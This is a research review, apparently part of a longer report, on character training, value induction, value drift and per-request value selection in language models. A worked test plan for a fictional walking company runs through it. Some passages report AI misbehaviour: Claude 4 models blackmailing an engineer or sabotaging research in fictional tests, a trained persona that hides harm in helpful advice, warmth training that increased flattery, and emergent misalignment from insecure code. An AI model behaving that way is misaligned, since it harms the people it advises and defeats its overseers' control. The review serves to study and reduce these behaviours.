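AI companies fine-tune assistants to shape their personality and values, which they call character training, but they have published few details of their methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first open version. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on eleven personas. Most are about manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three bear directly on values: an assistant that loves all living beings, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a deliberately misaligned one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

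For each persona, they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the humorous assistant's constitution, for example, one statement is that it isn't afraid to tease people gently. The training then had two stages.

The first stage was distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. Maiya and colleagues then ran DPO with the teacher's answers as chosen and the small model's as rejected, so every pair contrasted the new character with the old default.

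In the second stage the model produced its own training data. It answered ten prompts about its character, beliefs and values a thousand times each, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself in the same persona. Maiya and colleagues used these 12,000 transcripts for supervised fine-tuning, hoping that the model would learn details of the character that the constitution left out. The model did invent some details. For example, the Llama model with the nonchalant persona said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

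To test how firmly each model kept its persona, the researchers gave it 500 ordinary prompts, each with one of eight instructions to stop playing a role and answer as its real self. A classifier then guessed which of the eleven personas each answer came from. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines how often it is right when it names a persona with how many of that persona's answers it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.09.

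Characters set by a system prompt broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the three models, and the full fine-tuning method did better than distillation alone.

This is good evidence that training changes the default, but the comparison is slightly unfair. When a user tells a prompted model to stop role-playing, the model has two conflicting instructions and follows the later one, as some developers would want. If Piet tires of his rescue volunteer and asks for the ordinary assistant back, he should get it.

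The second test needed no such instruction. The original, untrained model answered a request, and the trained model then continued the conversation. The table gives the F1 scores for its follow-up answers.

| Model | Distillation alone | Distillation and self-written data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

One proposed cause of drift is a model's consistency with its own earlier replies. Maiya and colleagues' test bears on this because it replaces one of those replies with an out-of-character one. This sometimes made the distilled models revert to the helpful assistant, but much less often after the extra training. However, the test covers only two turns, and they did not run it on prompted or steered models.

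They also measured which traits a model prefers to show. They gave it two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then inferred the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such choices they calculated each trait's Elo score, the rating used in chess. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. So one page of text largely overrode the differences between three companies' models, though the shared teacher may have contributed.

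GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher model, also judged the coherence of the answers. It preferred the trained models' answers to the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma, and to the steered ones in 78% to 94%. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging risks bias and circularity.

They report almost no loss of general ability except in the misaligned persona. That is mostly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so both drops are probably real.

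### When training barely moves a model

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and training directly in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They covered fifteen values, including empathy, honesty, privacy and creativity, plus two undesirable ones, deception and violence. For each value, they selected pairs from four existing preference datasets in which only one answer expressed the value, marked that answer as preferred, and trained a rank-4 adapter with DPO. The models wrote 6,360 texts on political topics, and a Mistral model listed the values each text expressed.

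The table shows how often the target value appeared, averaged over the fifteen values. The SFT models have had supervised fine-tuning and no other post-training.

| Model | Untouched | Prompt asks for the value | Training, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| OLMo-2 13B, base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% |
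| OLMo-2 13B, SFT | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| OLMo-2 13B, instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B, instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% |

Base models ignored the prompt, presumably because they hadn't been trained to follow one, and fine-tuning changed them a little. For post-trained models, the kind companies deploy, one line in the prompt had several times the effect of fine-tuning. Combining the two had the largest effect on every model. The results varied widely between values. Models readily adopted justice and fairness but showed hardly any violence or deception, because their safety training worked against those values.

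The training data may explain why DPO had a much larger effect for Maiya and colleagues than for Arora and colleagues. Maiya and colleagues took their chosen answers from a strong model playing the target character. Arora and colleagues selected theirs from existing data collected for other purposes, where a value may show in only one phrase. Human annotators who checked samples of these chosen answers found the target value in 77% on average, but in only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues also used smaller adapters and a learning rate ten times lower.

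### The stage at which values settle

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation of why preference training can have so little effect. They followed two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, through both main stages of post-training. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on eleven topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. They use "value drift" to mean change during training, not within a conversation.

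Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, set the models' stances quickly. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and an early ChatGPT model, the smaller Llama's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after only 9% of the training. On Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the same model instead became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Both datasets were assembled to teach models to follow instructions, but their examples also had the leanings that the model picked up. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

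Preference training, the second stage, changed stances much less when Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets. They call the change minimal. That is fair for DPO, which moved no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate, but it understates the effect of SimPO, a variant of DPO, which raised support on climate change by 0.27.

They suspected that the answers in these datasets differ more in style than in stance, so the model has little to learn from them. To check, they generated 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO on these pairs raised the smaller Llama's support on immigration by 0.53 when it was trained to prefer the supportive answers. When it was trained to prefer the opposing answers, it moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises any move away from the starting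 model, left its stance almost unchanged in both cases.

Preference training can therefore shift a value if the paired responses clearly disagree about it, and it works best in the direction the model already leans. Such training would help the walking company more than the mountain-safety charity, since the models Liscio and colleagues tested already favour self-direction. According to Bhatia and colleagues, a 2026 post by Engels and co-authors describes a similar pattern for safety training in Google's Gemini.

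The two groups disagree about the effect of β. With a value prompt also in place, Arora and colleagues found creativity in 51% of texts at β = 0.01 and 10% at 0.9, averaged over their models. This fits the theory. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β kept the model closer to where it started. Both may be right, because a large β produces stronger updates at first but they fade sooner, so the result could depend on how long and how fast the training runs.

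### Training on survey answers

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this report's definition of a value in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They turned 594 statements about the ten Schwartz values into 16,000 survey questions and recorded how Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the model's own answers after changing the rating of every statement about that value to 1. As a control, they trained another adapter on the unaltered answers.

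On statements the models hadn't seen, the target value's rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while the ratings of other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. That shows only that the models learned to answer the survey differently. To test for other changes, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. Someone who values security will tend to side with the writer, so a model trained to rate security lower should side more with the friend.

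They measured the change in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts:

gain = Σ w · (p_after − p_before)

The weight w is 1 for the verdict that fits a lower regard for the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the remaining one. If the probability of the verdict that the writer was right to refuse drops from 0.6 to 0.5, and the probability of the verdict that the writer was wrong rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the gain is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, or 20%. A gain of 20% is therefore equivalent to moving ten percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite.

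Nie and colleagues compared their method with DPO and two versions of contrastive activation addition, all built from the same statements. The table shows average gains across the seven values that had enough posts.

| Model | Supervised training on ratings | DPO | Steering, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.1%, −0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | −3.6% | 0.7%, 1.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5% | 0.3% | 1.2%, −0.4% |

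Behaviour outside the survey changed modestly, by the equivalent of about three to nine percentage points of probability. The baselines didn't include a value prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether training was worth the extra effort over prompting. Raising a value worked less well than lowering it, which Nie and colleagues think is because the models already rated most values highly. The walking company might then do better to lower security than to raise self-direction. Lowering security did produce gains of 11% to 61%, but few people would want a mountain guide trained to care less about safety.

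Training on conformity shifted every model slightly in the opposite direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that three-quarters of the conformity statements used words like "follow", "obey" and "respect", whereas statements for most other values described choosing and pursuing things. They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in more active language, and the gain turned positive in all three models. Rewriting the statements for three other values in less active language weakened their gains, and on Qwen3 8B it turned universalism's gain from 14.6% to −11.8%. Training is therefore still sensitive to wording, but to the wording of the training examples, which a developer can control, rather than that of the customer's question.

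A text-based game gave similar results. Lowering the value placed on achievement reduced all three models' scores, which makes sense in a game about earning points. Lowering the value placed on power had mixed effects.

### What else changes

Training a model towards one value usually changes other behaviour too. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, models trained towards justice also expressed fairness, and models trained towards empathy also expressed understanding. Other effects were less desirable. Whatever the value, the models became more validating and used more language that suggested human feelings, and those trained towards humour claimed to have a body.

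The models also refused harmful requests more often after training on empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after training on deception or violence. Refusals fell most after training on creativity, which seems a harmless value. The models barely picked up violence, so this ranking is weak evidence of how dangerous it is as a training target. The side effects were measured in models that had a value prompt as well as the training, so some of them may be due to the prompt.

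Choi and colleagues (2025) also looked for this kind of harm, training Schwartz values into models by supervised fine-tuning and studying the effect on safety. Ibrahim and colleagues trained several models to be warmer and found that they flattered users more and made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. The walking company should watch for this, because an assistant that learns to respect Ruth's judgement could easily learn to praise it.

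The effects of training can also spread from one subject to another. In an extreme case, Costa and Vicente found that training models on insecure code made them behave badly elsewhere. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such spread follows a rule. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on examples from one domain, either unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or flattering answers about law or medicine. They then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other domains.

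It followed a fairly simple rule. If p is the rate in the training domain and q the rate in another, then

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function that turned utility gaps into probabilities in the Thurstonian model. Take an invented pair of domains with a = −0.5 and b = 0.6. If half the answers in the training domain show the behaviour, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and the other domain's rate is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If the training rate is 84%, the other rate is 54%.

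For each pair of domains, nearly the same line fitted all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from the other four, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The spread from one domain to another is therefore fairly predictable, but less so for unsafe advice. For example, unsafe sports advice spread to medicine much less in OLMo-3-7B than in the other models.

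Changing the learning rate, the adapter's rank or the amount of regularisation mostly reduced the spread of a behaviour only by making the model learn it less. Training only the last three layers did lower the slope of spread against learning for unsafe advice. In the case of medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. Flattery was about as common in the new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers were trained.

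If a company trains a model to respect a customer's judgement on its own narrow subject, such as ridges, the model might do the same in answers about medicines or loans. Training only the late layers may not prevent this, because such respect closely resembles flattery.

### Values from written principles

If training on narrow examples can affect a model's wider behavior in unwanted ways, a developer might hope to improve that behavior by training on written principles. The two companies with the most detailed written principles published evidence on this in 2026, but their results support different conclusions.

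In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's research to reach a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

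The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, unlike those in the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice that fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. About 3 million tokens of this data lowered the rate to about 1%, while the test-like transcripts took 85 million tokens to do the same. Nearly all of the effect depended on having Claude rewrite each answer while it was shown the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step the rate was 19%.

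They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large mixture of the two cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

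OpenAI got a weaker result from a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional dilemmas, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. The two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents. After reasoning training, they behaved mostly alike in ordinary chat, and neither differed from an untreated copy in tasks where the model acts on its own. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on the documents about AIs that choose badly behaved better.

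Anthropic may have seen more transfer than OpenAI because of what its text contained. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories. OpenAI's documents described choices in scenarios, not the principles of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI also left out safety training afterwards to isolate the effect, whereas some of Anthropic's best results combined documents with good example answers. OpenAI calls its findings early and remains interested in other versions of the method.

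OpenAI also measures how closely its finished models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) scored models on 596 short conversations that test 225 points of the document. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so its score may be a little high. The prompts are everyday, non-adversarial requests, and Guo and Wolfe leave longer conversations and adversarial settings to future work.

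All this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it concerns whether a model avoids plainly bad behaviour or follows a rulebook. The walking company wants a model to favour one good thing over another, and a model that never blackmails anyone might still favour either one.

### A fixed value meets a changing customer

Liscio and colleagues prefer methods that a developer can change between requests, because a value in the weights is the same for every customer. Maiya and colleagues see less conflict between training a value and adapting to users. They distinguish character training from fitting an assistant to each user's preferences, but suggest that a trained trait such as open-mindedness could make a model better at adapting. The company could try this by training the assistant on the reasons for leaving the decision to customers, which are that they know their own abilities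 and have heard the risks. Given those reasons, Dev's fainting clearly matters, whereas thousands of examples that all end with "it's your decision" might teach only the phrase. Anthropic's results make this approach plausible, though no one has tried it on a trade-off of this kind.

These experiments also don't show that a trained value outlasts a prompted one over a long conversation. Maiya and colleagues stopped at two turns, Nie and colleagues collected single verdicts, and Arora and colleagues scored single texts. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the default assistant persona also comes from training, and Lu and colleagues saw three models move far from it within fifteen turns when users were distressed.

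These tests also leave out honest disagreement. An instruction to drop the act gives the model no reason to change its mind, so a model that ignored everything its users told it would do well on them, as it would on MANTA. A fair test would run the prompted and the trained assistant through the same forty messages, in which some customers gave good reasons for caution, some gave bad reasons, and some only repeated themselves. The steadier assistant would be the one that changed its advice only for the good reasons.

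## What follows for systems that choose values to fit each request?

The walking company could let software choose the values for each request instead of using one value prompt for every customer, as it has so far. The software would read Ruth's question, identify the values it involves, and write the ones that fit her into the prompt before the model answers. Experiments suggest that this brings single answers closer to a person's priorities, provided the prompt also names the values that should have lower priority. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect lasts through a conversation. The software might also choose different values when Ruth rewords her question, a problem that a fixed prompt doesn't have.

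### Sources of values

A system that chooses values to fit each request needs a set of values to choose from. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected values from the public and arranged them in a "moral graph". They recruited 500 Americans who matched the country in age, sex and politics. A GPT-4 chatbot asked each of them how an assistant should answer one of three questions, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It kept asking what the person pays attention to in such choices until it could write a values card, a short list of those things. A card might mention looking for actions that affirm the girl's autonomy. Participants then read stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained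 an arrow between the two cards, labelled with a context such as "When advising someone in distress". The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which scores a value highly if people judged it wiser than other high-scoring values.

Such a graph suits a system that works request by request, because each arrow gives a context and shows which value ranks lower in it. In a prototype, GPT-4 described the moral context at each turn of a conversation, looked for similar contexts in the graph, and used the matching card to write its reply. So the guiding value could change when Dev mentions his fainting. But the demonstration was a single conversation with one of the researchers, so it doesn't show how reliably replies follow the cards. The graph also covers only three questions, and GPT-4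 wrote the stories, which may have swayed the votes. The same three researchers and many others later made a broader proposal, covering institutions as well as AI, in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025).

Other systems get their guidance without interviews. In *SPRI* (2025), a model writes principles for each request, a second model critiques them, and the principles then guide the answer. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgements to learn which features of a situation make an ambiguous action acceptable. A system could also use the customer's own values.

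### Two values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this last approach. They started with the profiles of 959 Americans who had answered a 57-item version of the PVQ, which covers nineteen Schwartz values. They picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, with each value as the top priority in eight of them. Language models then wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two values from different parts of the circle against each other. In one, the writer has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on the writer's help.

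A classifier (a language model with instructions for labelling) rates each value's relevance to the request, r, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplies r by the user's score for the value, u, which is positive if the user rates the value above their own average, and picks the two values with the highest products. The table shows how this might work for Ruth, with invented numbers and only five values.

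| Value | Ruth's score, u | Relevance to the ridge, r | u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Stimulation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Benevolence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Achievement | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

The prompt would tell the model that Ruth strongly values self-direction and stimulation, and that security is a lower priority for her. The software would leave out achievement, her highest value, because the question doesn't involve it. If a request involves no values, the software adds nothing.

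Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this prompt with several alternatives on 132 dilemmas kept out of training. The alternatives included steering vectors and LoRA adapters, which also targeted the two selected values. The researchers paired each dilemma with all 152 profiles, giving 20,064 replies per method. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and the researchers computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning supported the advice.

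| What the model received | Agreement, Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
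| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Selected values and steering | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

Demographic details did not help, and selected values did better than the full profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh could only prompt, showed the same order, with 0.354 for selected values and 0.214 for the full profile. For Llama, the adapters and the prompt worked about equally well alone and much better together. For Qwen, nearly all the improvement came from the prompt. Steering added almost nothing and made reasoning worse, though the researchers had not tuned it as carefully for that model.

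Even the best of these correlations leaves plenty of room for error. Suppose a user ranks the five values in a dilemma A, B, C, D, E, and the reply ranks them C, A, D, B, E. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.5.

The scores may also overstate how well the best methods work. GPT models wrote the dilemmas, labelled their values, expanded the training examples for the adapters and rated the replies. The adapters could therefore have learned to write in ways that GPT models recognise as expressing a value such as achievement. The prompts also contained definitions of the selected values, which a model could echo. When 51 people rated the value content of replies, they scored the target values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale with the selected-values prompt than without it (4.62 against 4.44). Their ratings of other values didn't change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not have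 people rate the adapters' replies.

The fall in reasoning quality may be smaller than the table suggests. People rated the reasoning at 4.10 with no information about the user, 4.04 with selected values and 3.88 with selected values and adapters, while GPT-4o's averages were 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think GPT-4o partly penalises the values themselves, because it gave lower scores to replies that favoured self-interested values even when only the prompt had changed. That is plausible, but the human ratings are a weak check because agreement between two people rating the same reply was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 means chance. People also never rated the combination of prompt and steering, which had the lowest score.

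The methods worked less well for some users than for others. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, grouped by the user's top value.

| User's top value | Nothing about the user | Selected values | Selected values and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power through money and possessions | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
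| Protecting nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, are the hardest to steer towards, probably because the model's defaults are cautious and prosocial. After steering, the model does agree least with users who hold these values. But agreement rose by 0.45 for users who put power over people first, compared with 0.37 for those who put nature first, so much of the problem for power is that the model starts further from these users' values. For users who put achievement first, agreement also rose less, by 0.32.

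All these figures describe single answers, so they measure how strongly a method affects a model but not how long the effect lasts. A prompt with adapters might work better than a prompt alone on the first message, yet its effect might fade just as fast. The advantage of selected values over a full profile could also shrink or grow after forty messages.

A company would also have to decide which requests need this. In 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between values. Value profiles are also sensitive data. The researchers want users to give informed consent and be able to withdraw it, and they warn that advice matched to someone's values is probably more persuasive. For example, the walking company could use Ruth's love of excitement to sell her a walk she shouldn't take.

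### Examples in place of a stated value

Few customers will answer 57 questions before they ask about a ridge. The company might instead have the model infer the value from their past choices. Suppose Ruth has picked five route guides that leave the decision to her, and all five happened to be short. The model then has to guess whether she will prefer a long guide that leaves the decision to her or a short one that tells her to join the group.

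In *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), each of thousands of test cases began with up to 40 choices made by a user. The user always preferred options that combined one value with one surface style, such as avoiding harm and formal language, to options that combined another value with the opposite style. The test question then swapped the styles, so the model had to choose between the user's preferred value and preferred style. Nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B, chose the value in only 30% of tests on average, with rates from 23% to 40%. The larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones, and more examples made no difference. Asking the models to reason first lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because their reasoning focused on the styles. Explicitly telling them to go by the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

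The examples fit both answers to such a question, so neither is wrong. A model with no preference between value and style would score 0.5, so a score of 0.30 shows a lean towards style, not a failure to understand values. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the perfect overlap between value and style as a worst case, and real choices would usually contain some clues to tell them apart. They didn't test people on the same questions. In one of their checks, people who were told which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time. Models also did well on these checks when given this information.

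The practical lesson is to state the value in the prompt, because one recorded preference can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons (*Beyond Preferences*, 2026). The company could still use Ruth's history by having a model propose a value from it and asking her to confirm it. The prompt would then state the confirmed value instead of listing guides she once liked.

### Consequences for the design

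Naming a few relevant values is good advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the clause about lower priorities from the selected-values prompt, agreement fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as the 0.292 for the full profile of nineteen values. Naming two values therefore improved agreement only when the prompt also named what they should outrank, though the shorter prompt did keep the reasoning better (3.88 against 3.64). Two is also not a proven optimum. The researchers chose it because more steering vectors made the text less coherent, a reason that doesn't apply to prompts.

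*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger-looking evidence for short prompts. It tested models that judge which of two replies a given user would prefer. With the user's full profile of about 200 statements on values plus some style preferences, the best judge was right less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%. However, the test included only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly from the relevant preferences alone, which partly explains the 99%. The gap still shows that judges struggle to find the relevant lines in a long profile. The judges also leaned towards style when a user's value and style preferences pointed to different replies.

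It makes sense that the clause about lower priorities matters so much, because when principles conflict, whoever applies them must decide which one to override (*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, 2026). A prompt that only praises Ruth's independence leaves the weight of her safety up to the model, which will probably fall back on its baseline bias. The company's prompt should therefore say that self-direction comes before security, and say when it doesn't, for example if the customer is ill.

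A value that goes against the model's baseline bias is likely to fade in conversation. The drift figures from Liscio and colleagues support this once we subtract the user's own effect. Between the first and tenth turns, prompts for the value the model doesn't favour lost some of their lead in all 12 combinations of model, trade-off and user, by 0.78 on average. Prompts for the favoured value faded less, losing some of their lead in 7 of the 12 combinations and 0.34 on average across all 12. Part of the difference may arise because prompts that oppose the bias have more effect to lose.

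Repeating the value during the conversation helps some models. When the prompt opposed both the user and the model's bias, reminders cut the drift of the two Llama models by 37% to 78%. They barely changed Qwen3-14B's drift on power, which was 1.30 without them and 1.29 with them.

A system that chooses values for each request writes a new prompt every time, so it can repeat the values with no extra effort. But even a newly written system prompt sits at the start of the text. Li and colleagues found that repeating an instruction next to the user's messages worked better late in a conversation, so the chosen values probably belong there too. The software should also read the whole conversation before it chooses, because it would miss the fainting if it read only Dev's last message.

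The software's choice of values can itself be unstable. In Ruth's example, stimulation ranks second with a score of 0.4, ahead of benevolence at 0.15. If she asks again without mentioning the thrill of the ridge, the classifier might rate stimulation as irrelevant. Benevolence would then rank second, and the software would prompt the model to weigh her family's wishes. The model could follow both prompts perfectly and still give Ruth two different answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest personalising the relevance ratings, because the same situation raises different values for different people. Personalised ratings would fit each user better but could make the choice of values less predictable.

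Combining a prompt with trained weights produces the strongest single answers. Arora and colleagues found the same when they trained values into models, although the training alone did little for post-trained ones. The combination somewhat reduces reasoning quality and requires a separate adapter for each value. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained adapters on short replies, the models became terse and ignored the trade-offs, so the researchers used GPT-4o to expand the examples into full advice. Combining a prompt with steering is harder to recommend, since it reduced reasoning quality more and made almost no difference for Qwen. We don't yet know whether either combination lasts longer than a prompt alone, though character training gives some reason to hope so.

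Finally, a developer should audit a trade-off in both directions. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, that prompts could shift many models only so far, because the models started out skewed and moved more easily one way than the other. Liscio and colleagues found the same problem with steering, which ruined the text in one direction but not the other. This matters more for a system that chooses values than for the walking company's fixed prompt, because a system that serves everyone will sometimes have to tell the model to put security first and sometimes last. A developer who tests it only with adventurous customers will learn little about how it treats cautious ones.

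### A test with 600 answers

The walking company can test all this at modest cost. It takes one dilemma, the ridge, and varies three things:

- five wordings of the question, including a neutral one and Ruth's "stupid"
- four roles or tasks, namely the plain assistant, the rescue volunteer, the author of a trip plan and the author of an email to the customer's family
- three conversation lengths, with the question in the first message, after ten messages and after forty

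These make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 set-ups. Ten answers to each give 600 answers per value. The company should run the test with a prompt for self-direction, with a prompt for security and with no value prompt, which makes 1,800 answers for the trade-off. A judge model or a person marks each answer 1 if it leaves the decision to the customer and 0 if it tells them to join the group. The company should run the test at the same temperature it will use for customers.

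The ten repeats of each set-up measure noise. If the true share of 1s is 80%, the standard error for ten answers is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points, so single set-ups are too noisy to compare. Each wording has 120 answers, which reduces the standard error to 3.7 points. The difference between two wordings has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

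That is enough to detect only large effects. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changed details of moral scenarios and found that most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a rule. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,000 answers per wording. The company probably doesn't need that precision, since a customer won't notice a 5-point change.

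Wording should make no difference, so any gap between wordings that is too large to be noise is unwanted. For roles and conversation lengths, the company needs the run without a value prompt as a comparison. Suppose these are the shares of answers that leave the decision to the customer, averaged over the five wordings.

| Set-up | No value prompt | Prompt for self-direction | Effect of the prompt |
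|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant, first message | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Rescue volunteer, first message | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Plain assistant, after forty messages | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

With the value prompt, the volunteer leaves the decision to the customer 35 percentage points less often than the plain assistant does. Without the prompt, the gap is 20 points. Those 20 points come from the role itself, and the company may well want them. The other 15 points are a loss in the prompt's effect. Each share is based on 50 answers, so this loss has a standard error of about 13 points and could easily be chance. After forty messages, the prompt's effect has dropped by 30 points, which is more than twice the standard error. That drop is unwanted if the messages were about trains and sandwiches.

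The company also has to check that the assistant changes its advice when it should. It can run ten of the forty-message chats twice each, with and without Dev's remark that he fainted. The advice should be more cautious with the remark. Writing down the wanted changes before the test helps, since almost any result is easy to justify afterwards.

The test can go wrong in three ways. Ten answers from the end of one chat may all reflect something odd in that chat, so the ten answers for a long conversation should come from ten different chats. Simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model that played the user scored 1.53 out of 5 for resembling a user, and steering raised this to 3.42. Old chats from customers who have agreed to their use would be better. Finally, a judge that marks 10% of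 answers wrongly at random will shrink a true effect of 40 points to 32, so a person should mark a sample as well.

A system that chooses its values also needs to record the ones it chose for each answer. If the advice and the chosen values both changed, the company should fix the software that chooses the values. If the advice changed but the values didn't, the model isn't following the prompt, and training might help.

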